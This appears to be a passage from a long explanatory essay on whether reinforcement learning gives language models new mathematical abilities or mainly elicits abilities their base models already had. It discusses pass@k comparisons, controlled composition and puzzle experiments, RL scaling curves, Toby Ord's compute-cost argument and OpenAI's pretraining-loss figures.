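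The result also depends on where the continuation starts. A model that would almost never look for a counterexample on its own may find the right one quite often once the text it continues includes "we construct a counterexample". The researcher has to start the continuation before the difficult choice, and experts may disagree about which choice that was.

Even a good estimate can't establish whether the idea was in the training data. The model may assign a tiny probability to a method that appeared there once, in an obscure paper, and it may assign a high probability to a step that nobody has ever written down. As with Move 37, a low probability shows only that a choice is unusual. The estimate is more useful for finding out what reinforcement learning changed, but few outsiders can make it for the strongest models because their developers don't release the base models.

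### What a machine style can show

If we can't trace a proof's source, we might still check whether it looks like human work. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry text from about 300 BC. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. In each proof, the models could use only the definitions, the basic assumptions and earlier propositions, and they didn't receive the human proofs.

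Li and colleagues compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. They measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of items both cite by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites four items and another cites six, with three in common, the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. The average overlap was about 0.68 between the runs of Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 0.37 between those runs and Heath. Overlap between different models was also generally higher than overlap with Heath.

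The difference comes largely from how much the proofs spell out. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. If Heath cites one proposition, and a model cites the same proposition plus four definitions that Heath left unstated, the overlap is only 0.2 even though the argument is identical. Li and colleagues classified Opus's proofs and found that about 68% followed Heath's reasoning at a different level of detail, 5% had exactly his citations, and 27% took a different route. About 7% of Fable's proofs and 35% of GPT-6 Astra's took a different route.

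So the models have a recognisable style, which Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". This style is evidence that the models weren't reciting Heath, but only weak evidence that they found new strategies. A proof that differs from Heath's may still match one in a later textbook, and mathematicians have had more than two thousand years to write alternatives. The comparison also includes only one human author, and two geometers working independently might overlap with each other no more than the models overlap with Heath.

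A low overlap with a source doesn't show that the source was missing from a model's training data. In this study, the models' citations overlapped with Heath's by only 0.37, even though the *Elements* was almost certainly in their training data, since it is one of the most widely reproduced books in mathematics. The study also can't establish whether reinforcement learning created the style, because that would require running the same test on the base models.

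AlphaZero's unfamiliar style impressed people because AlphaZero won with it. Proofs of Euclid's propositions can't be ranked by wins, since a correct proof by an unusual route establishes the same theorem as the proof in Heath's edition.

### When every ingredient was published

All these checks are hardest to apply to a result that combines published ingredients in an unpublished way. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes several examples, including one in which Gemini used the Kirszbraun extension theorem, from a distant area of mathematics, to get past an obstacle in computational geometry. The unit distance proof is similar. A search finds sources for nearly every part of such a result but not for the combination, so both critics and supporters of the leap forecast can cite the result as evidence.

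Human mathematicians often combine known ideas too. First Proof's Problem 3 asked when a weighted sum of random zeros and ones has at least a certain chance of reaching its average. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov wrote that their main novelty was noticing a link to a 40-year-old conjecture about sums of numbers, which let them use another mathematician's published theorem. They considered the observation worth "a nice note" but not a fundamental breakthrough. ProofCouncil, the only system that passed, did not find the link, though it proved a family of cases that seems to be new. If we don't count combinations of known ideas as original when a machine finds them, we can't count Milojević and Sudakov's contribution as original either.

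But counting every combination would be too generous. With 10,000 known techniques there are about 50 million possible pairs, and most have probably never appeared together in a proof. An unpublished pair is therefore easy to find but usually worthless, and the achievement is in picking a useful one. If nothing in the literature pointed to the useful pair, picking it would take about 26 bits of information, because 2²⁶ is about 67 million. If earlier papers had narrowed the field to 1,000 plausible pairs, it would take only about 10 bits.

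A useful new combination of known ideas can count towards a leap in results without showing that training produced the leap. Searching the training data can't settle whether reinforcement learning taught the model to find the combination, because the search doesn't show how the model chose among ideas it had already read. To find that out, we have to compare the model with its own base model.

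## Testing whether reinforcement learning created the ability

When a model trained with reinforcement learning solves a problem that its base model failed, the training may have taught it something new. But the base model may already have been able to solve the problem once in every few hundred attempts, and nobody noticed because researchers let it try only once. To find out, researchers let the base model try again, sometimes thousands of times.

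### How the pass@k test works

Researchers give the base model and the trained model the same problems, with answers a program can check. They take many samples from each model and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained model nearly always leads at k = 1. If the base model catches up as k grows, training mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. If the trained model keeps or extends its lead, training has probably added an ability.

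Taking exactly k samples gives a noisy result, because one lucky attempt can decide whether a problem counts as solved. Researchers instead take a larger number of samples, n, count the correct ones, c, and use the formula

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose 2 of 16 samples are correct and we want pass@4. Of the 1,820 ways to choose four samples, 1,001 contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%.

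Rare abilities take many samples to find. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a test of that size would miss the ability more than a third of the time. After n attempts without a success, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n.

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the base model has an even chance of getting each one right. Its chance of producing the whole solution is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, one success would cost about a trillion dollars on average.

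Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. In this sense, any base model can already write any proof, so saying that it "has" an ability is informative only if we also say how many attempts it needs.

### A pessimistic result and a reply

The best-known use of the test suggested that reinforcement learning adds very little. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after training, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models typically caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems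 than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves and tested it on mathematics problems they had kept out of training.

| Training steps | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became almost three times as accurate on one attempt but lost the ability to solve some problems. This can happen because training makes the approaches that earned rewards more probable and all others less probable. If a problem needs one of the less probable approaches, the trained model may never try it. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 when it had many attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

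One of their controls makes this result more convincing. They tested a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it beat its base model however many attempts both had. So the test can detect an added ability, but it didn't detect one in the models trained with reinforcement learning.

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA replied the same year with a project called ProRL. They trained a small model of 1.5 billion weights for much longer, and took steps to keep its answers varied. They argued that base models catch up mainly in areas where they are already strong, and that long training can add abilities in other areas, such as unfamiliar logic puzzles.

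Wu and colleagues then retested ProRL on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some puzzles. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard type of graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version was right on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the earlier version still led at the largest number of attempts tested.

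A few of these gains and losses are probably luck, since a model that solves a question about once in 8,000 attempts will solve it in some tests and not in others. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one, and ProRL seems to have gained a few abilities but lost more.

However, ProRL's starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning, so the starting model was not really a base model. If that training gave R1 a new ability and the starting model learned it from R1's reasoning, the test would count it as an ability the starting model already had. The comparison therefore measures only what further reinforcement learning added.

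### Teaching a model to combine what it knows

Yue and colleagues used public benchmarks, so nobody can be sure what the base models had read about such problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this uncertainty by inventing a task. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, what each function does, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row, rewarding only the correct final string.

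After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, the model got better at longer chains. With functions it had not practised combining, its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Practising single functions didn't help with longer chains. Imitating correct solutions to the same two-function problems didn't help either, and a copy of the model trained that way never scored above 2.6% on chains of three.

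The pass@k results depended on difficulty. On chains of one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained model given more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On chains of five, the trained model's lead grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies missed new skills partly because they used problems the base models could already solve. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide the trained model's lead on the hard ones.

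The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown scored about 17% on puzzles with three numbers, and 35% after reinforcement learning on strings alone. A model that had trained on strings but not learned those basics failed completely.

Other experiments have found less evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, but the models rarely combined those skills successfully, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of solution. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve longer chains of problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even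 though it could solve each part separately.

This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, but the difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. They trained on chains of two, which their model sometimes solved from the start. In *Select and Improve*, the training chains had three to five parts, so a model that had never seen a chain would almost never have earned a reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Most of the ability in that experiment came from first training the model on examples of combined functions, which brought accuracy to between 40% and 48%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%.

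### Going from no successes to full marks

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way to start reinforcement learning on problems the model had never solved. They based their task on Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a new programming language for the machines and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. On 100 test puzzles from one family, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none in 128 attempts each. With 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%.

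Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt earned a reward of zero. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, until the model very occasionally solved a whole puzzle. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly until the model solved the entire family of puzzles.

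This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability. The model had no solutions to imitate, lucky guesses can't explain a program that passes every test, and the starting model was far from solving the puzzles. People designed the partial rewards, but those rewards measured progress and didn't show the model what to do. However, in a second task, simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and some new combinations of familiar problems but mostly failed when a problem needed a different approach, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever.

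Researchers can also control what the base model learns. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. The model first got better at single rules. It then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut and reused the shortcuts on new problems. A copy that learned by imitating its own correct attempts produced many invalid shortcuts instead. The main result held for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, where the trained model could find, in 16 attempts, short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

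These shortcuts are probably the closest this research comes to strategies that training created. They were new to the model, but the researchers who wrote the rules could have worked them out. The experiments therefore support, on a very small scale, the forecast's claim that reinforcement learning can create new abilities, but none of their results exceeds human ability.

### Recovering the gain without training

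Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning a base model could match without any change to its weights.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, collected 29 school-level word problems that a small Qwen model solved after training but not before. The base model got these problems wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but it solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. This is clear evidence of elicitation, but the problems were not hard for the base model, which was right on 23.5% of single samples.

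Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain in another small model was in presentation. They identified the internal signals that training had strengthened, then artificially strengthened the same signals in the base model. Most of these signals related to formatting and the layout of steps. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. The share that were correct in any format changed much less. After 2,000 further training steps, though, the share correct in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than the format.

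In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This opening raised the model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to choose this opening by itself.

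Opening an answer with "Okay" works because the word opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in the last part of Olmo's text training. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model, the accuracy of answers opening with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. The base model had therefore learned from examples to reason at length, and reinforcement learning mostly taught it to start the way those examples start.

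On harder problems, an answer's opening explains less of the gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed the choice of token at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Using the base model's own most probable token at such positions gave 14.7%, so the trained model's choices added 3.7 percentage points.

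The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, and the trained model intervened about 250 times in each, or at about 4% of tokens. Critics can take this low percentage as a sign that training changes little. Many of the changes may affect only the wording, but a tutor who corrected a student's proof in 250 places would deserve much of the credit for it. The base model can write the text between these interventions, but it can't make the choices at those points well on its own. Training likewise improved AlphaGo Zero's choices among moves it could already play.

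The joint method also solved more problems than the trained model when each had 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%). Training had narrowed the range of answers, as Yue and colleagues found, and letting the base model write most of the text restored some of that variety.

A trained model's style of reasoning isn't good evidence of new ability. Models often write "wait" before they correct themselves, and people have taken this as a sign that reinforcement learning taught them to reflect. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 training runs on base models that didn't use the word. It stayed almost absent in 17 of them, even though accuracy across the runs rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, so much of the improvement didn't depend on it. Models usually picked up "wait" from reasoning examples in their training data.

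### Why the results may not apply to frontier models

The models in these experiments are small, most with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. A larger base model can already use more techniques, which could leave less for reinforcement learning to add. But it also occasionally solves harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning more to build on. We can't tell from small models which effect is stronger.

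Most of the training runs were also short. If Sun and colleagues had stopped 400 steps after switching to full rewards, they would have concluded that training taught the model almost nothing. Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue that the pessimistic finding is largely true when answers are limited to a short length, the set of problems is narrow, and rewards only distinguish right from wrong. Frontier developers don't have to train under those conditions. Whether more training keeps improving models is a separate question, which depends on how gains change with computing power.

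Lucky guesses can make a base model look better than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the problems the models solved most rarely. On an easier benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6. Their finding also held for programming, where guessing is much harder. Lucky guesses therefore probably don't explain it, but they could easily account for a few problems on a small test.

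Base models that reinforcement learning hasn't influenced are also becoming harder to find. Olmo's text training included machine-written reasoning, and developers can generate such text with models that have had reinforcement learning. A new base model may then inherit abilities that reinforcement learning gave an older model. In the usual comparison, those abilities would count as learned from text, which would underestimate reinforcement learning's contribution over several generations of models.

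The largest gap in the evidence concerns frontier models. Outsiders can't run the test on the systems that produced the proofs of 2026 because the base models haven't been released.

### A test that could show a leap by training

A developer could run this test or give outside researchers the access to run it. It should use problems that strong mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but that the trained model solves fairly often, say in one attempt out of four. Lean should check the proofs, which rules out lucky guesses. The base model should get the best available opening, some worked examples, and the same tools and length limit as the trained model. Otherwise it may fail for a trivial reason, such as an opening that lacks the word "Okay".

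OpenAI estimated that its ten results in summer 2026 cost $2,000 in total, or about $200 each. At $200 per attempt, 10,000 attempts by the base model would cost $2 million per problem, which a frontier developer could afford for at least a few problems. If all 10,000 failed, the base model's success rate would probably be below 0.03%, and the trained model would be more than 800 times as likely to succeed. If the base model solved most of the problems within a few hundred attempts, the elicitation account would be right for those problems, however impressive the proofs were.

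Even zero successes in 10,000 attempts would not be enough to show that reinforcement learning created a new strategy, because a base model can fail on a long proof just by making many small mistakes. To check for this, researchers could give the base model the finished proof up to different points and see whether it finds the next step. If it usually did, training had mainly made the model reliable over long arguments, which is a valuable new ability but not a new strategy. If the base model almost never found one particular step, and experts agreed that nobody had used the idea before, the case that reinforcement learning created a new strategy would be much stronger.

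The developer would also have to show that training on human data could not have produced the same ability. It could train a second copy of the base model on a large set of human-written proofs, using as much computing power as the first copy's reinforcement learning. DeepMind did something similar in 2017, when it compared the self-taught AlphaGo Zero with a copy that had learned to predict expert moves. If the copy trained on human proofs solved the same problems, reinforcement learning would not have been necessary. To count as a leap by training, this copy would also have to fail, and the model trained by reinforcement learning would have to succeed with ideas that neither it nor mathematicians had at the start.

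## Reading reinforcement learning scaling curves

Comparing a trained model with its base model shows what one training run achieved, but not what a run ten times as large would achieve. To estimate that, researchers draw a scaling curve, which plots performance against the computing power used. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the computing power by ten. A straight line means that every tenfold increase brings the same gain, so each gain requires ten times as much computing power as the one before it.

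The curve should keep rising after the model has passed the best humans if reinforcement learning works on language models as it did on AlphaZero. If it mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, the curve should level off once the model reliably does what the base model could do occasionally. Curves also level off or keep rising for reasons unrelated to either account.

### The saturating curve in ScaleRL

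The first large systematic study of these curves, often called ScaleRL, appeared in October 2025. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted their results more reliably than the power laws researchers use for pretraining, the initial training on text. The curve is

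R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and R is the average share of attempts that are correct. R0 is the value of R before this training begins, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. Cmid is the value of C at which R has risen halfway from R0 to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at R0 = 0.2 and has a ceiling of A = 0.7, with B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. After 10,000 GPU-hours it scores 0.2 + 0.5/2 = 0.45. After 100,000 it scores about 0.65, and after 1,000,000 about 0.695. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 20 percentage points, and the next adds about 4.

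Short runs can mislead developers choosing between training methods. A second method with a ceiling of 0.6 and a Cmid of 3,000 would score 0.51 after 10,000 hours, ahead of the first method's 0.45, but it would never get past 0.6. Khatri and colleagues used their curves to identify which design choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model approach it faster. The base model also matters a great deal. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a larger model in their study needed only a sixth as much reinforcement learning to match one with 8 billion weights.

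The ceiling is hard to estimate before the curve starts to bend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and both fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly. Predictions in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computing power already used, but the plateau usually appears far later. In the example above, such a line drawn through the scores at 5,000 and 20,000 hours would predict 0.62 at 40,000 hours, close to the true 0.60. At 1,000,000 hours it would predict an impossible score of just over 1.00, compared with the true 0.695.

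Khatri and colleagues tested their models on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. According to the course page *Reinforcement Learning*, they used 1,000 problems with 16 attempts at each. An average over attempts can rise because the model solves more problems or because it solves the same ones more often, so the curve alone doesn't show whether training created new ability or elicited ability the model already had. A is a ceiling for one kind of problem and one way of training, not for the model's ability in general.

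### Why a bounded test has to flatten

No model can score more than 100% on an ordinary test, so the curve must eventually flatten, even if the model's ability keeps growing. Suppose every tenfold increase in training multiplies a model's odds of solving a typical problem by ten. If the odds start at 1 to 1, they rise to 10 to 1, then 100 to 1, then 1,000 to 1, which gives scores of 50%, 91%, 99% and 99.9%. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that training had nearly stopped working.

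These scores follow the ScaleRL formula exactly, with R0 = 0, A = 1 and B = 1. The formula can therefore describe scores that level off either because the model has stopped improving or because it has nearly reached the test's maximum score.

A plateau well below 100% looks more like a real limit, but it may have other causes. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, even a perfect solver will level off at 95%. The test may also contain a group of much harder problems. Suppose that 70% of the problems have a Cmid of 10,000 GPU-hours and the other 30% have a Cmid of 100 million, with R0 = 0 and B = 1 for both groups. The score will be about 70% and barely rising after a million hours, but it will reach 85% after 100 million. A researcher who stopped at a million would wrongly report a ceiling of 0.7. Long flat stretches do happen. Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model stayed below 1% for about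 450 training steps before it suddenly improved.

### Ord's argument that the gains cost too much

Toby Ord's case against reinforcement learning, published in October 2025, rests more on how much computing power it takes than on any limit to what it can achieve. He started with two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. They plotted o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition, one against the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computing power used for answering. OpenAI had left the numbers off both horizontal axes, but Ord could tell that each covered about a 100-fold increase in computing power.

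Over that range, longer reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In a later chart for o3, o1's successor, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training grew by a factor of 10,000, which supports this estimate.

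Ord concluded that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it reason for three times as long. He checked this against several benchmarks, where o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 needed about three times as many to match GPT-5. His rule predicts this if each model received roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before. OpenAI hasn't published those amounts, so the check partly assumes what it is meant to test.

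He also argued that much of the benefit came from longer reasoning. Training a base model into an early reasoning model improved its answers somewhat at a fixed length, but it helped much more by teaching the model to make good use of answers about 30 times as long. Those longer answers add to the developer's costs every time someone uses the model, whereas training is paid for once.

The early gains took little extra compute because developers had started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the compute used for pretraining. If the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, or 5.5 times as much. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its rivals were close. He roughly estimated that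 a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would now take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Ord's explanation is that this kind of training teaches a model very little per unit of computing power. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text, but here it gets at most one bit of information, a pass or a fail, at the end of a long attempt. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem because it also learned from its search at every move.

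Ord argues that, for language models, the next gains from reinforcement learning are too expensive to reach, which would prevent a leap as effectively as a hard limit on performance. His charts don't suggest that reinforcement learning only elicits what a model already knows. The lines were still rising after a 10,000-fold increase, and he accepts that reinforcement learning has taken other systems past human level.

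### The replies, and what later models showed

Several readers replied that Ord had measured how much compute one generation of methods needs. One pointed to ScaleRL, published the same month, as evidence that a better training recipe can change both the maximum performance and the compute needed to reach it. Another objected that xAI's chart had no numbers, so it was weak evidence that reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining. A reader who agreed with Ord answered that we can't extend a trend by assuming that someone will find a new cause for it when the old one runs out. That is a fair demand for evidence, though developers had been finding methods that need less compute for years.

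Others thought developers had scaled up computing power but used poor training tasks, so better tasks would bring a big jump. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rejected this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He expected better tasks to matter a great deal, but argued that they had already produced much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so more such improvements would be needed just to stay on the existing trend. He applied the same reasoning to companies that fix badly run training, since even a fourfold gain in efficiency equals only about half a year of normal progress.

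Greenblatt had changed his mind about this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but that large increases in reinforcement learning had brought progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. One commenter on the later essay expected the payoff to take longer, with companies learning to do reinforcement learning well in 2026 or 2027, because rivals had been slow to match OpenAI's earlier chatbots. The commenter thought that arguably only Anthropic had caught up, after a year and a half, and that Google still hadn't after more than two years.

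Progress didn't slow in the months after these essays. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which has no fixed maximum because harder tests can extend it. On this index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. Epoch AI also found that the best score's growth rate almost doubled after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived.

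Epoch AI found both a jump and a trend about two to three times as fast as the one for other models. If reinforcement learning had only released a fixed amount of hidden ability, we would expect the jump and then a return to the old pace. But Ord's argument can also explain the faster trend, as long as developers were still multiplying a small training budget by ten every few months.

The timing at different companies points towards reinforcement learning as the cause of faster progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer notes that progress roughly doubled in speed once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later, whereas others credit the later acceleration to AI agents that help with research. The data are sparse, and two companies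 are a small sample.

### How AlphaZero's strength scaled

The best evidence of what open-ended improvement looks like comes from board games. In 2021 Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, on boards of different sizes. After a slow start, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 points to a program's Elo rating, enough to beat one with a tenth of the training in about 95% of games. In 2022 Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similarly regular scaling for AlphaZero in Connect Four and Pentago.

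Even in Hex, the curves eventually flattened because the programs reached perfect play. Larger boards delayed the plateau and left more room to improve, so the game caused it rather than the learning method. Mathematics has no equivalent of perfect play, because there is always a harder theorem to prove. A language model's curve in mathematics therefore need not flatten for this reason, as long as developers can keep finding problems that the model solves some of the time.

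Jones also found that ten times as much training let a program match its old strength with about a fifteenth of the search during play. Ord estimates that a language model given ten times as much reinforcement learning still needs about a third of the reasoning to match its old performance. This is probably the clearest numerical difference between the two cases, but the comparison is rough because Jones trained small networks from scratch on small boards and Ord read his figures from charts with no scale.

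### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In the Hex experiments, only the program and the computing power it received improved. Language model developers also keep changing the base model. OpenAI showed by how much in November 2026, when its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.

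The overfeed.news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.91, or 40%. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is 47%.

Small improvements per token compound over a passage, so a drop of 0.15 in loss per token makes a 20-token passage e^3, or about 20, times as likely. If the key step of a proof behaved like this average passage, a base model that used to write it once in 1,000 attempts would now write it once in 50. A batch of 16 attempts would then contain a success 28% of the time, compared with 1.6% before. The same reinforcement learning would work much better, and anyone who didn't know about the new base model would probably credit the reinforcement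 learning. The effect on a hard proof could be larger or smaller, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the lines, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

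OpenAI's record divides into two periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. The clearest case is GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A better base model can't explain much of that difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's rise to 155.1 belongs to the same period, which counts against the idea that gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had stalled by October 2025. From GPT-5.3 onwards the base models improved quickly too, so we can't credit reinforcement learning alone for later gains, including the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026.

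OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz isn't sure that the figures allow for this. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the drop but thinks it has an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve may show OpenAI catching up rather than a new long-term rate.

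The chief scientists of the two leading companies draw different conclusions. Pachocki writes that other methods are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which is close to the elicitation view. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) replies that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that Kaplan also argues that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities while the loss barely changed. Kaplan is right that the loss misses a lot, but these facts don't settle the disagreement, because they would also hold if the training had drawn out abilities that were already in the base model.

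Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows an acceleration to match the fall in loss. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens, and that which of the two strengths OpenAI's models relied on has changed over time. Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may have slowed in 2026 just as gains from pretraining sped up, which would fit Ord's forecast. Alternatively, the indexes may be too coarse to show the change.

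### Separating training, reasoning time and the base model

To work out what reinforcement learning contributed, a developer would have to change one thing at a time. The invented scores below show how this might look on one fixed set of problems.

| Base model | Reinforcement learning | Token limit per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Little | 2,000 | 30% |
| Old | Little | 60,000 | 36% |
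| Old | Much | 2,000 | 38% |
| Old | Much | 60,000 | 62% |
| New | Much | 60,000 | 80% |

With the old base model and short answers, more training adds only 8 points. The longer answer limit then adds 24, and the new base model adds the last 18. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows might credit the whole 50-point gain to reinforcement learning.

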